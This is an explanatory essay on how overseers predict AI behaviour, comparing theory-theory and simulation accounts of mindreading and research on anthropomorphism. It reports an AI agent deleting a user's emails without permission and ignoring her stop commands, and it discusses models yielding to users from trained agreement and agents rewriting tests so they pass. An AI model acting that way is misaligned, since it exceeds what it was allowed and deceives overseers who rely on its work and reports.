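# How Human Overseers Form Mental Models of AI Systems, and Where Those Models Fail

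## Mental models and the two accounts of how people read minds

Anyone who gives work to an AI system, or checks its output, needs some idea of what it will do next. People form such ideas readily, usually without knowing how the system works inside. Research on this draws on two older fields: the psychology and philosophy of how people understand one another, and the study of how people understand the machines they use.

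In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had a small accident that illustrates the problem while using an AI agent called OpenClaw to tidy her email. Such an agent connects a large language model to software that lets the model run commands on a computer. Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of writing to predict text. They then train it to answer as an assistant would, partly by rewarding the kinds of answer that human evaluators prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF).

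Yue told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and to take no action until she said so, according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog. This worked on a small test inbox for weeks, and she came to trust the agent, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Then she pointed it at her real inbox, which was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the record of a long session so that the model can carry on from it. The shortened record no longer contained her instruction, and the agent began deleting. From her phone she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands kept executing, and she had to run to the computer to stop them. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*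 (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Yue admitted to a "rookie mistake".

She had expected the agent to follow an instruction on a large inbox as it had on a small one. When it did not, she tried to stop it with plain words. Both would have been sensible with a human assistant, who does not forget an order because there is more mail. Her posts do not show why she expected this of the agent. She may have pictured it as someone who had understood her, or she may have extrapolated from weeks of good behaviour, as one might with a new dishwasher. The difference matters in practice because people who predict in these two ways need different warnings.

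Yue was acting as an overseer, which here means anyone who must judge, correct, approve or delegate to an AI system. Overseers include evaluators who rate a model's answers during training, employees who supervise a system in use, and ordinary users who check its work.

### Mental models

Yue had a mental model of the agent, an internal picture that she used to predict what it would do. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of the outside world in their heads and try out actions on it before they act. In 1983 Philip Johnson-Laird built a theory of reasoning on this idea, in which people draw conclusions by constructing a model of the situation the premises describe and checking what is true in it, without needing formal rules of logic. Donald Norman applied the idea to the design of everyday machines, and stressed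 that users' models of their devices are incomplete and change over time but often work well enough.

In human-computer interaction research, a mental model is always a model for some task. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, define mental models as "internal cognitive representations of the behavior of designed systems". Such a model has to let the user predict how the system would respond to her actions, but it does not have to describe how the system works internally. People can set a refrigerator's controls correctly without knowing the thermodynamics of the cooling cycle. Someone can also know that a language model consists of billions of numerical parameters and still be unable to predict whether it will get a given question right.

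Popowski and colleagues tested how well people can predict an algorithm's behaviour without knowing how it works. They showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, told them nothing about the algorithm, and asked which of two new posts it would rank higher. Participants did best when the algorithm tracked a concept they would readily recognise, the concept was coherent, and the algorithm applied it much as they would. When even one of these conditions failed, accuracy fell close to chance. The algorithm's complexity mattered much less. People could predict some rankings produced by a language model but not some produced by counting words.

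The task was only a choice between two posts, which is much narrower than predicting how an agent will act in an inbox. But the third condition, which the researchers call alignment (agreement in how a concept is applied), bears directly on how people predict. A participant who judges which post is more political and gives that as her prediction is using her own judgment as a stand-in for the algorithm's, and she will be right wherever the two agree. She could also have reached the same answer from a general belief about what such algorithms favour, and her score would be the same. Since the 1980s, philosophers have debated a very similar pair of explanations for how people predict each other.

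### Mindreading by theory

People commonly predict what someone will do by working out what that person believes, wants and intends. This is usually called mindreading. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), Steve wants a banana and believes there are none left at home but some at the grocery store. Someone who knows this can explain why he has gone out, predict where he is heading, and meet him there. Psychologists often call the same ability "theory of mind". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* reasonably objects to that label because it presupposes one answer to how people read minds.

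That answer is the theory-theory. On this view mindreading applies a body of knowledge about how minds work, most of which people could not put into words. The knowledge consists of rough laws connecting what people perceive, believe, want and do. The one that matters most for predicting action is the law of the practical syllogism:

*If S desires an outcome G, and S believes that doing A will bring about G, then, other things being equal, S will decide to do A.*

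The qualifier "other things being equal" is necessary because S may want something else that A would spoil. The law also takes S's beliefs and desires as given. To work those out, the predictor needs further principles, for example, that a person with working eyes will see an object in front of her if the light is good.

Theory-theorists disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff hold that children build it as scientists build theories, by making predictions and revising when the predictions fail. Much of the argument is about the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, a child watches a puppet called Sally put a toy in one place and leave the room. Another puppet moves the toy, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Four-year-olds mostly say she will look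 where she left it, while three-year-olds tend to say she will look where it is now. Henry Wellman interprets this as a change of theory, from treating a belief as a copy of reality to understanding that a belief can be false.

Nativists such as Alan Leslie think instead that the core of the theory is innate and matures in a mechanism dedicated to minds. In Leslie's account, three-year-olds already have the concept of belief. The mechanism's default output is that other people believe whatever is true, and small children cannot yet suppress it. If Gopnik and Meltzoff are right, people can presumably revise their theory when they meet a new kind of agent. An innate theory might fit such an agent badly and be slow to change.

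Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, use "theory" very broadly to mean any stored body of information about a domain, whether or not anyone could write it down as rules. Their claim that theory and simulation are the only serious candidates for explaining how people read minds depends on this broad sense. By the same standard, an overseer's half-formed impression of how chatbots tend to behave is a theory of chatbots.

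### Mindreading by simulation

In 1986 Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently denied that people need such a theory. They argued that people can use the mind they already have, their own, as a model of someone else's, a view known as the simulation theory.

Stich and Nichols gave one of the clearest descriptions of the mechanism, though they were trying to refute the proposal. A person's decision-making system ordinarily takes in her beliefs and desires, produces a decision, and passes it to the systems that control her body. If she can disconnect it from those systems and run it "off-line", she can predict what another person will do by feeding it pretend beliefs and desires, the ones she thinks he has. She then uses the resulting decision as her prediction instead of acting on it. If her system resembles the other person's, and the pretend inputs are close to his real beliefs and desires,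 the prediction will often be right.

Alvin Goldman later divided the process into three stages. In the first, simulation, the predictor runs the process and ends up in a pretend mental state. In the second, introspection, she notices this state in herself and recognises what kind it is, such as a decision or a feeling of disgust. In the third, attribution, she judges that the other person is in the same kind of state.

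Gordon has never accepted the middle stage. In his most recent statement of the view, *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (2025), he argues that the brain doesn't need to inspect itself and then draw an analogy. By default it treats the facts as shared by everyone. When a woman steps around a puddle, an observer explains that she did it "because there was a puddle", without mentioning her beliefs. The observer has to disconnect that fact from a person's planning only when the person misses it, like a man engrossed in his phone who walks straight into the puddle. Gordon compares this with video compression, in which each frame starts as a copy of the last and the system encodes only the changes.

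One argument for simulation is that it is simpler, since a brain that can use its own processes to predict similar minds does not need to store general laws about them. Gordon and Goldman add that philosophers have had little success in stating such laws. Stich and Nichols reply that linguists have not written a complete grammar of any natural language either, yet nobody concludes that speakers lack grammatical knowledge. They also argue that simulation is no simpler once the two theories are compared as wholes.

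A chess example helps distinguish the two routes. A player leaves a pawn unprotected as bait. If her opponent takes it, he will lose his queen a few moves later. Will he take it?

If she goes by theory, she starts from what he wants and believes. He wants to win material and believes that taking the pawn will do that. She infers from the law of the practical syllogism that he will decide to take it, other things being equal. If she also knows that experienced players distrust free pawns, she adds this as another premise and becomes less sure.

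If she simulates, she imagines playing from his side of the board with his aims, and uses her own decision-making to choose a move. She notices that she has decided to take the pawn and predicts that he will decide the same, without consulting any generalisation about chess players.

Both routes lead to the same forecast here, so a correct forecast does not reveal which of them she took.

Stich and Nichols illustrate the contrast with an aeroplane. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed can calculate the answer from its specifications and the theory of aerodynamics, or she can build a model and test it in a wind tunnel. The second method also needs a little theory, since she must know which properties of the plane to copy. If she only imagines a model in a wind tunnel, what it does will depend entirely on what she already knows about planes, so she is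 still relying on theory, even if it doesn't feel that way. Someone predicting another person is in a different position, because they have a real human mind to use as the model. How much this helps them predict a machine depends on how similar the machine is to a human mind, which is disputed.

### Egocentric errors

Simulation works only if the predictor keeps her own mental states out of it. The chess player knows about a trap that her opponent is unaware of. If she includes that knowledge in her simulation, she wrongly predicts that her opponent will see the danger and leave the pawn alone. This is an egocentric error, in which a person attributes to someone else the state she would have herself in that situation.

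Simulation theorists expect such errors to be common. In their account, a predictor makes no adjustments until she notices a relevant difference between herself and the other person. Even then, it takes effort to hold back her own beliefs and preferences while she decides on that person's behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone predicting an acquaintance's vote. Candidate A seems to her the obvious choice on any reasonable criterion. To predict a vote for candidate B, she has to recall things the acquaintance has said and done, and then imagine choosing as a rather different person.

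The standard human example is the curse of knowledge. People who know something tend to assume that others know it too. The three-year-old who says Sally will look in the toy's new hiding place makes the same kind of mistake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this in favour of simulation theory, while noting that some researchers disagree. The support looks modest, because a theory-theorist can build in the same bias. Leslie, for example, proposes an innate mechanism that by default attributes true beliefs to others, without using anyone's own mind as a model. The neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe, a leading defender of the theory-based approach, told Gordon in writing that she agrees people explain most everyday action by facts and bring in mental states as corrections. Gordon replies that this starting point follows automatically from his account, in which one system both plans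 a person's own actions and interprets those of others, whereas a theory-theorist has to stipulate it. His point about elegance is fair, but it doesn't give experimenters a way to decide between the two accounts.

A more telling test varies the predictor and holds the target fixed. Researchers can give two groups the same description of someone, vary only what the predictors themselves know or want, and compare their predictions. Simulation theory implies that the predictions should differ, unless the predictors correct for the difference between themselves and the target. Theory-theory gives no particular reason to expect this without an extra assumption. If predictions change when people learn something about the kind of system they are dealing with, but not when their own preferences change, that counts as evidence for theory-theory.

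Some errors are hard for simulation theory to explain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a simulation can fail either because the predictor's decision-making differs from the target's or because the pretend inputs do not match the target's real states. Stich and Nichols pointed to experiments in which people make systematic errors although neither explanation seems likely. A theory-theorist can attribute these errors to a gap in the folk theory, but a simulation theorist cannot, because a simulation uses the predictor's own decision-making mechanism and should not depend on what the predictor believes about it.

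In a related 1977 experiment, the psychologists Nisbett and Bellows compared people's own accounts of their reactions with the predictions of observers who had only a general description of the situation. The two sets of answers were statistically identical and equally inaccurate, which suggests that both groups applied the same mistaken ideas about what influences people. A simulation theorist might answer that a bare description gave the observers the wrong inputs, but that would not explain why the participants, who had been in the situation, made the same mistakes.

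### Hybrid views

Many theorists have concluded that neither account is enough alone. Nichols and Stich argued outright against simulation in 1992, but by 2003 they had given it a supporting role in an account that still centres on theory. Goldman and Heal give simulation the main role and theory a smaller one.

Heal's distinction between what simulation can and cannot predict is especially useful for thinking about machines. She confines simulation to rational steps between states that have content, such as beliefs and desires. If someone wants sushi and believes he can order it by calling a certain restaurant, a predictor can imagine having the same desire and belief, and see that he will call. If he has taken a drug, the predictor cannot work out its effects by imagining being in his place, because the drug causes them without giving him reasons. The predictor needs information about what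 the drug does to people.

Yue's accident falls on both sides of this line. An assistant that understands an instruction to wait has a reason to wait, and one can predict that it will by imagining oneself in its position. Compaction is more like the drug, because it removed the instruction without giving the agent any reason to drop it. Foreseeing that takes knowledge of how the software handles long sessions, which nobody gets by imagining being a conscientious assistant with a full inbox. Yue very probably had that knowledge, since she named the cause when she posted about the accident, but weeks of success with a small inbox had given her no occasion to use it.

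## Whether people can simulate a mind unlike their own

Imagining oneself as a conscientious assistant helps to predict an AI agent only to the extent that the agent behaves like one. Starting with the example of a person imagining being a bridge, philosophers were debating how much simulating something depends on being like it long before there were AI agents to supervise.

### The collapse argument

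In 1987 Daniel Dennett argued that simulation theory is really a form of theory-theory, an objection now known as the collapse argument. He imagined pretending to be a suspension bridge and wondering what he would do when the wind blew. Whatever came to mind would depend on his knowledge of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of someone who falsely believes that no bridge can carry more than its own weight. When she imagines a three-ton elephant walking onto a two-ton bridge, she will imagine the bridge collapsing, because her pretence relies on her own theory of bridges. Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different, and concluded that it too must rely on "something like a theory".

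Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman replied to Dennett that simulating a person differs from simulating a bridge because the predictor has a human mind of her own to use. If the target works in relevantly the same way as she does, she can simulate it just by running her own mind. They agreed with Dennett that simulating a radically different target requires a theory to guide it.

Frank Jackson answered in 1999 that simulation still requires a theory if it relies on likeness. If my mind is a good model of yours only because we are alike, then I must assume that we are alike when I use it, and this assumption comes from a general principle such as "human beings are psychologically similar". One reply is that a method can depend on a fact its user does not know, just as salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure whether or not anyone knows the chemistry.

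The reply seems right, and that is a problem for overseers. If people can simulate a mind without first judging that it resembles their own, nothing in the process stops them from simulating one that does not. They will do it just as easily, and the answer may feel just as natural.

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, raised a harder version of the problem herself. On a definition she takes from Martin Davies, a person tacitly knows a theory if, for each of its propositions, a separate element inside her plays the matching causal role between premises and conclusions. Heal imagines someone who can disconnect her own heart and run it on pretend inputs to predict other people's heartbeats. When she is told that a man has climbed three flights of stairs, the answer, 120 beats a minute, comes to her mind. The size of her heart and the resilience of its muscle each affect many of her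 predictions, as the axioms of a theory of hearts would. By Davies's definition, she has a tacit theory of hearts just because she can consult her own. A mind used in the same way would also count as a theory, and simulation theorists and theory theorists would have nothing left to disagree about.

Heal avoids this problem by denying that simulation is an experiment on one's own mind. She holds that the ability to think about someone's thoughts extends the ability to think about their subject matter. To predict what a friend will conclude about interest rates, one has to think about interest rates. Most people know that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action, but they cannot work out from this alone which action will follow from a particular set of beliefs. A theory that predicted the action would have to specify which of countless background facts matter in each case, which is one form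 of what AI researchers call the frame problem. Heal doubts that everyone tacitly mastered a solution in early childhood.

Her answer may work better for some kinds of simulation than for others. According to *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation* (2003), the threat of collapse is small when people simulate someone's reasoning about facts. The threat is very large when they simulate decisions, if Hume was right that reasoning can't move anyone to act without a desire.

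Heal remarks in passing that an unhooked mind, treated as a theory, is guaranteed to be true provided that it resembles the things it predicts. This condition matters more to an overseer than whether such a mind deserves the name "theory", because she loses the guarantee when her own mind does not resemble the system in front of her. She then has to notice the difference and correct for it, which takes knowledge of the system. Otherwise she will make an egocentric error.

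People can sometimes predict a system unlike themselves because it produces the same output they would. A pocket calculator does not add as a person does, but a person can predict its answer by doing the sum. Language models learned from human writing, so their outputs may match people's more often than their construction would suggest. According to the persona selection model, an assistant behaves as a humanlike character that the language model has learned to enact, which would mean that these systems partly meet the similarity condition.

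### Which AI behaviours simulation could reach

Heal limits simulation to rational steps between states that have content, and philosophers dispute whether an AI has any such states. Simulation can probably still predict the output of an AI that has none, as long as that output follows from the meaning of the input by steps a person would find reasonable.

Much of what assistants do meets that condition. If someone tells an agent that she has a meeting in Leeds at nine and asks for a train, the agent will probably look for one that arrives before nine. People predict this by thinking about trains and meetings, much as Heal describes.

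Other behaviour does not meet that condition. Language models receive text in chunks that are often several letters long, so they can miscount the letters in a word they use correctly. They can also give two different answers to the same question, because the software usually picks each next chunk partly at random. Imagining being a well-meaning assistant would not help someone predict either behaviour, just as it would not have helped Summer Yue predict compaction.

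An assistant may abandon a correct answer when the user objects. An overseer can predict this by imagining that she would do the same out of politeness or self-doubt. But if the model gives way because training rewarded agreement, those motives may play no part, and her predictions will hold only where training happens to produce the same behavior as politeness or self-doubt would.

*Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols's reply to Heal, calls her restriction unprincipled and proposes a different one. The objection is strong if simulation theorists decide that a process was not rational only after people have mispredicted it, because then no misprediction could count against their theory. An overseer has the same problem. The restriction helps her if she can tell in advance whether a behaviour comes from a rational process, which she can do for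 compaction and for counting letters, but hardly for giving way under pressure.

### The argument from error

Stich and Nichols had a more general objection, based on the mistakes people make about each other. A simulation should reproduce any quirk in human choice, whether or not the predictor knows about it. They argued from several experiments that predictions of behaviour are instead "cognitively penetrable", meaning that they depend on what the predictor knows about the subject.

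In one study, shoppers rated the quality of garments that were in fact identical, and strongly preferred those furthest to the right. Few people predict this result, and almost all the shoppers denied that position had influenced them. In another study, experimenters used a fake test to persuade people that they were good at telling real suicide notes from invented ones, and then explained the trick. Many still believed they were good at it. This surprised even psychologists, who had long relied on such explanations to undo the effects of their deceptions.

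Their best-known case is a lottery run by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who sold one-dollar tickets in an office football pool. She let some buyers choose their ticket and handed one to the others. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, the buyers who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. Stich described the set-up to large classes of undergraduates, and almost none of them predicted the difference.

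Paul Harris and Goldman replied that the students had fed the wrong inputs into their simulations. Langer's buyers each knew only one condition and had held their tickets for days. The students heard about both conditions, and only a minute or two separated the sale from the offer to buy the ticket back. Stich and Nichols conceded that the objection was fair and, with two colleagues, designed a better test.

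*Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* (Nichols, Stich and colleagues, 1996) began by showing that people ask more for a lottery ticket they chose, even without a delay. Thirty people spent about five minutes judging whether 15 sentences were grammatical, and each received a ticket for a $30 lottery as a reward. Those who were handed a ticket then asked $1.60 for it on average, and those who picked one of three asked $6.29. The researchers then filmed an actor going through the same procedure, made two tapes that differed only in whether he chose his ticket, and showed each to a separate group. On average, the 39 people who saw him receive a ticket predicted that he would ask $9.37, and the 38 who saw him choose predicted $7.82. Without the guesses above $15, which the researchers thought were not serious, the averages were $3.47 and $4.62. Neither difference between the groups' predictions was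 statistically significant.

The same viewers also predicted the actor's judgments of the 15 sentences, and got 84% right. The researchers themselves find it plausible that people predict such judgments by simulation, reading a sentence and asking whether it sounds right to them. So, after watching the same tape, the viewers did well on a task that suits simulation and badly on one that required a fact about choice that most people don't know.

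This is good evidence against the simplest simulation theory, but the viewers only watched someone else choose a ticket. If a ticket feels more valuable only when a person really chooses it, imagining the choice may not have the same effect, and the viewers' simulations would still have had the wrong inputs. The trimmed averages also differ in the right direction, though by far less than the real prices did.

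Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, strengthened the argument by looking at which mistakes people make. In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult sat in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Both saw that a bead was moved from the round dish into a bag, but the bead was hidden and only the child knew it was green. When asked what colour the adult thought it was, four-year-olds overwhelmingly said red. A child who projected her own knowledge would have said green, and one who simulated the adult well would have said that the adult didn't know. "Red" makes sense if the children believed that anyone who doesn't know something gets it wrong. Saxe accepts that wrong inputs explain the curse of knowledge, but points out that a simulation theorist must still explain why the inputs were wrong in this particular way.

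Adults make comparable mistakes. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how their spouse would answer. People took credit and blame about equally, but each expected the other to claim more credit and less blame. Students who did not know the couples expected even more self-serving answers. Saxe writes that adults generally expect other people to be more rational than they are, but overestimate the biases their culture recognises; both mistakes match what people believe about minds.

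*Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* offers replies to the objections based on both the children's and the adults' mistakes. Nichols and Stich themselves later moved part of the way towards simulation, proposing a strong initial presumption that accurate mindreading uses simulation and inaccurate mindreading does not. Saxe reasonably rejects this presumption, because people keep a rough theory only if it is usually right, so a theory can also produce accurate predictions. An overseer who predicts an AI well may therefore be using either simulation or a theory, and her mistakes are better evidence of which one she uses than her successes are.

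### A test for predictions about AI

Comparing different people's predictions about the same target can also help to separate the two accounts when the target is a machine. Suppose two supervisors predict whether a coding agent will run a command that might delete files. One would run it herself and the other would not. If each expects the agent to do as she would, their errors vary with their own inclinations, which suggests simulation. If both instead revise their forecasts when they learn that the agent is a language model and not a fixed script, whatever they would do themselves, their errors vary with their beliefs about a category, which suggests theory. If neither supervisor would run the command and both expect the agent not to run it, the result fits either account. Much real data is ambiguous in this way because studies often record only the prediction. Experiments on self-projection,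 in which people predict that an AI will choose as they would, are more useful because they also record the predictor's own choice.

The test gives only suggestive evidence, since each pattern has another possible explanation. A supervisor might treat herself as a sample of one and infer that because she would run the command, most competent agents probably would too. Her forecast would then match her own choice even though she reached it by inference. Beliefs about a category can also enter a simulation through its inputs, as when someone who thinks that machines feel no fear leaves fear out when she imagines being one. Saxe grants that such a hybrid can explain all the errors she describes, though it loses the simplicity that made simulation attractive.

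Experimenters can rule out the explanation that a predictor is using herself as a sample of one by changing something about her that she would never count as evidence about the agent. For example, they might tell her the answer to a puzzle before she guesses whether the agent will solve it. If she then rates the agent as more likely to solve it, she has probably failed to set her own knowledge aside. This result would not settle whether she is simulating the agent, because a theory-theorist could still explain it by Leslie's proposal that people attribute true beliefs by default.

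### Warnings from AI alignment

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want, have reached much the same conclusion as Heal and Goldman about minds unlike our own. One of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In his essay *Humans in Funny Suits*, he argues that humans evolved to predict others by putting themselves in their place, which he calls "empathic inference", because the only minds our ancestors had to model in detail worked more or less like their own. Nobody understands the brain well enough to build one, and he thinks people can predict one another only because they can set their own brains to imitate someone else's.

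Simulating another mind with our own fails when that mind has emotions we have never felt, or lacks ones we have. Yudkowsky imagines an alien with no sense of humour watching a Marx Brothers film. Telling it funnier jokes would help no more than speaking English slowly and loudly to foreigners who don't know the language. His example of something truly alien is natural selection, which builds complex machines without feeling anything. Biologists spent decades learning to stop attributing human motives to it.

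The claim that imitation is the *only* way to predict a brain is too strong. The errors that Saxe collects suggest that people also constantly use general beliefs about minds. Yudkowsky's own example is further evidence against the claim, because biologists learned to predict natural selection well by using mathematics and experiments instead of empathy. His argument that simulation fails for alien minds is better, but it doesn't show that a given AI is alien in the relevant respects. He was writing before large language models existed, and these learn from what humans write.

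Alignment researchers also use the term "gemini modeling" for understanding part of another mind by having its twin in one's own. A coffee cup means much the same to two people, so each can understand what the other does with one. A goal or concept has its implications only within the rest of the mind it belongs to. Someone whose mind is similar in those other respects can tell what the goal will lead to in a new situation, but someone who only knows that the goal is there may not be able to.

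The term is used in a dilemma about human-level AI. If such a system shares most of what gives humans their abilities, engineers could probably scale it up very fast, since software minds are much easier to copy and enlarge than biological ones. If it doesn't, people cannot use their familiarity with human minds to work out what it is trying to do, which makes it hard to align.

The second half has exceptions. Familiarity with a system's behaviour can be enough as long as its circumstances do not change in kind. Yue's familiarity stopped being enough when she moved to a larger inbox. A person who shares a particular ability with the system may be able to predict how it will use that ability in new circumstances. Some constraints, such as those of law or mathematical proof, might also shape behaviour in similar ways whatever produces it.

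These exceptions are more useful to an overseer than the dilemma itself, which depends on whether an AI shares *most* of the sources of human ability. Nobody knows how to measure that, and even the dilemma's proponents accept that minds can be alike in many respects and to different degrees. For an overseer to predict a particular behaviour, the AI only has to resemble her in the ways that affect that behaviour.

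The opposite mistake is to expect an AI to behave like a stereotypical machine. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call this mechanomorphism in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their examples is the idea that an AI might destroy humanity like a runaway lawnmower, without knowing that people wanted something else. They think a sufficiently capable AI would know exactly what its operators meant, but worry that it would not care.

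Yudkowsky and Soares's main case is Garry Kasparov. In 1989, as world chess champion, he declared "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" In the first game of his 1996 match against IBM's Deep Blue, the computer offered a pawn for long-term advantage, which he had thought no computer would do, and he lost the game. He won the match but lost the rematch a year later. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that he expected a machine to play like a human without intuition. Deep Blue did lack his kind of intuition, but it searched so many positions that its choices still reflected the long-term value of a pawn sacrifice. They conclude that anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism are one fallacy, the belief that a mind must work like a human's if it works at all.

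By his own account, after the first game in 1996 Kasparov tried not to give the computer any concrete goal to calculate towards, because it drifted without one. He thought this may have been his biggest advantage. His belief about how such machines work therefore helped him win, but it was no longer enough once IBM improved the machine. His mistake in 1989 was to treat the limits of existing programs as the limits of machines in general. People's errors also don't seem to come from a single fallacy. Someone who expects an agent to do tomorrow what it did yesterday, as a dishwasher would, is treating it like an appliance rather than a human.

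### Predicting from assumed rationality

Dennett's account of how people predict behaviour, which he called the intentional stance, requires no likeness between predictor and target. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. She then expects it to do whatever best serves those desires in light of those beliefs. This works well for Deep Blue. Its opponent assumes that it will find a good move and looks for the good moves, without having to imagine being a computer or suppose that it cares about winning.

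It is debatable whether this is a third way of predicting. Stich and Nichols's *Second Thoughts on Simulation* keeps a broad sense of "theory", in which the assumption of rationality counts as a small theory. A simulation theorist can add that Deep Blue's opponent uses her own chess-playing mind to find the good moves. Both points seem fair, because the stance describes what a predictor assumes but not how her brain makes the prediction.

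Asking what would best serve an agent, given how it was trained, leads to different predictions from self-projection. A careful programmer would never make a failing test pass by rewriting the test. If she asks what she would do in an agent's place, she will expect it to fix the code. She will expect it to consider rewriting the test if she instead asks what would best serve an agent that was rewarded in training only for passing tests.

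The main weakness of the intentional stance is its assumption of rationality. Saxe presents evidence that people already expect too much rationality from each other, and using the stance can lead them to make the same mistake about machines. The predictor must also know the system's aims, which is easy for a chess computer but much harder for a language model, whose training may have given it aims that nobody intended. The stance also can't be used to predict breakdowns. Dennett recommended predicting those from the system's design or, if the design has failed, from its physics.

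The two kinds of prediction can work together. Someone who knew from the software's design that Yue's instruction would be lost could easily have predicted that the agent would delete mail, because that is a sensible step when its only remaining task is to tidy an inbox.

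## When people treat a machine as a person and when as a machine

Summer Yue could have pictured her agent as an assistant under orders or as a program that shortens its own records. Psychologists have studied what leads people to each kind of picture, at first mostly with gadgets, pets and simple robots.

### What makes people see a mind

Anthropomorphism is attributing human mental or emotional characteristics to something nonhuman. In 1757 David Hume described it as a universal tendency. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) argued that it varies with three factors: how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, how much a person needs to explain and predict the thing, and how much she wants company.

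People know more about being human than about being anything else, and they know themselves best. According to *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013), they use this knowledge to fill in what they don't know about an animal or a gadget. Young children in industrialised cities, for example, attribute human capacities to animals until they learn some biology.

Human-like cues make knowledge about people seem to apply to a machine. In *The mind in the machine* (2014), Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, and others rode in one that controlled its own steering and speed. For some of the riders, the self-driving car had a name (Iris), a gender and a human voice. These riders credited the car with more of a mind and trusted it more than the other riders did, although it drove the same way for both groups.

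Waytz describes an experiment on the need to predict, in which participants watched videos of a robot. Those who were offered money for predicting its behaviour rated it as more humanlike. In three other experiments, people attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably than to predictable ones. People also credited their own computers with more of a mind the more often the computers malfunctioned. This is only a correlation, and people who think their computer is spiteful may also remember more of its failures.

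So an overseer may be most inclined to see a mind in an AI when it has done something she cannot explain. When a tiger attacked the entertainer Roy Horn on stage in 2003, people said it had gone crazy, and the comedian Chris Rock objected that it had simply acted like a tiger. The Daily Star's headline about Yue's agent, "OpenClaw goes rogue", similarly suggests a rebellion, when the software had dropped Yue's instruction.

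Such explanations make people feel that they understand. Waytz and his colleagues showed participants short films of moving shapes, a puppy, an alarm clock on wheels and a humanoid robot, and asked them to write about two of these in human terms and two objectively. Participants felt better able to understand and predict the ones they had written about in human terms. The study did not test whether their predictions were more accurate, and Waytz leaves open the possibility that the feeling is an illusion of control. An overseer with that illusion would be more confident without being more accurate, and would probably check the system less.

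The evidence on the need for company is weaker. Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008), in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction*, found that lonelier people attributed more human qualities to gadgets. They also made some people feel lonely by telling them, supposedly based on a personality test, that they would probably end up alone. These people then reported stronger belief in supernatural agents such as God, which is quite different from seeing a mind in a machine.

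*Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) treated the need for company and the need to predict as equally well-established reasons for anthropomorphising. A 2016 replication with 178 people, *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, replicated the link between loneliness and anthropomorphism, and found that people anthropomorphised less after thinking about a close, supportive relationship. But Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) tested the link again for gadgets, pets and supernatural beings, under a plan reviewers had approved in advance, and concluded there was insufficient evidence for it. Loneliness may still matter for users of companion chatbots, but it seems unlikely to explain much about someone who checks an agent's code at work.

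### Attributing a mind and using one's own

Attributing a mind to something is different from using one's own mind to predict it, and a person can do either without the other, so all this is not necessarily evidence for simulation.

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of geometric shapes moving around a screen, and all but one described it as a human drama with motives and feelings. The viewers may have imagined being the triangle, or they may equally have recognised a pattern, such as a chase or a bully, from what they know about people. Waytz lists three ways that attributing a mind to something could help a person make sense of events: it can complete a pattern, add information about what the thing is up to, or let her reason by analogy from humans, above all from herself. Only the analogy clearly draws on her own mind, and even then she could be reasoning from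 facts she knows about herself without simulating anything.

The reverse also happens. Someone who does a sum to predict a calculator's answer doesn't believe that the calculator thinks.

Questionnaires on anthropomorphism typically ask whether a robot has intentions, feelings or free will. They do not ask what participants would do in the robot's place, so they cannot detect self-projection. The answers show when people describe machines in mental terms, but not whether people then predict the machines' behavior by simulation or by theory.

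A warning that a system has no feelings may correct an overseer's belief about its mind, but she may still expect it to avoid any command she would avoid herself. Experimenters have separately tested whether removing an AI's human-like framing changes how people judge its ability.

### Social rules for computers

People can behave socially towards a machine while denying that it is a social being. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass collected the early evidence in *The Media Equation* (1996). In their best-known experiment, a computer tutored people and then praised its own performance. Some participants evaluated the tutoring on the same computer, and others on a different computer or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave more flattering evaluations, much as people do when a teacher asks for feedback in person, even though participants in this research insisted that they would never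 be polite to a computer.

Nass and his colleagues' account, "computers are social actors", holds that cues such as language and turn-taking trigger social habits automatically, whatever a person believes about the machine. For that reason, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this account from anthropomorphism, which it defines as an intentional attribution of human-like features.

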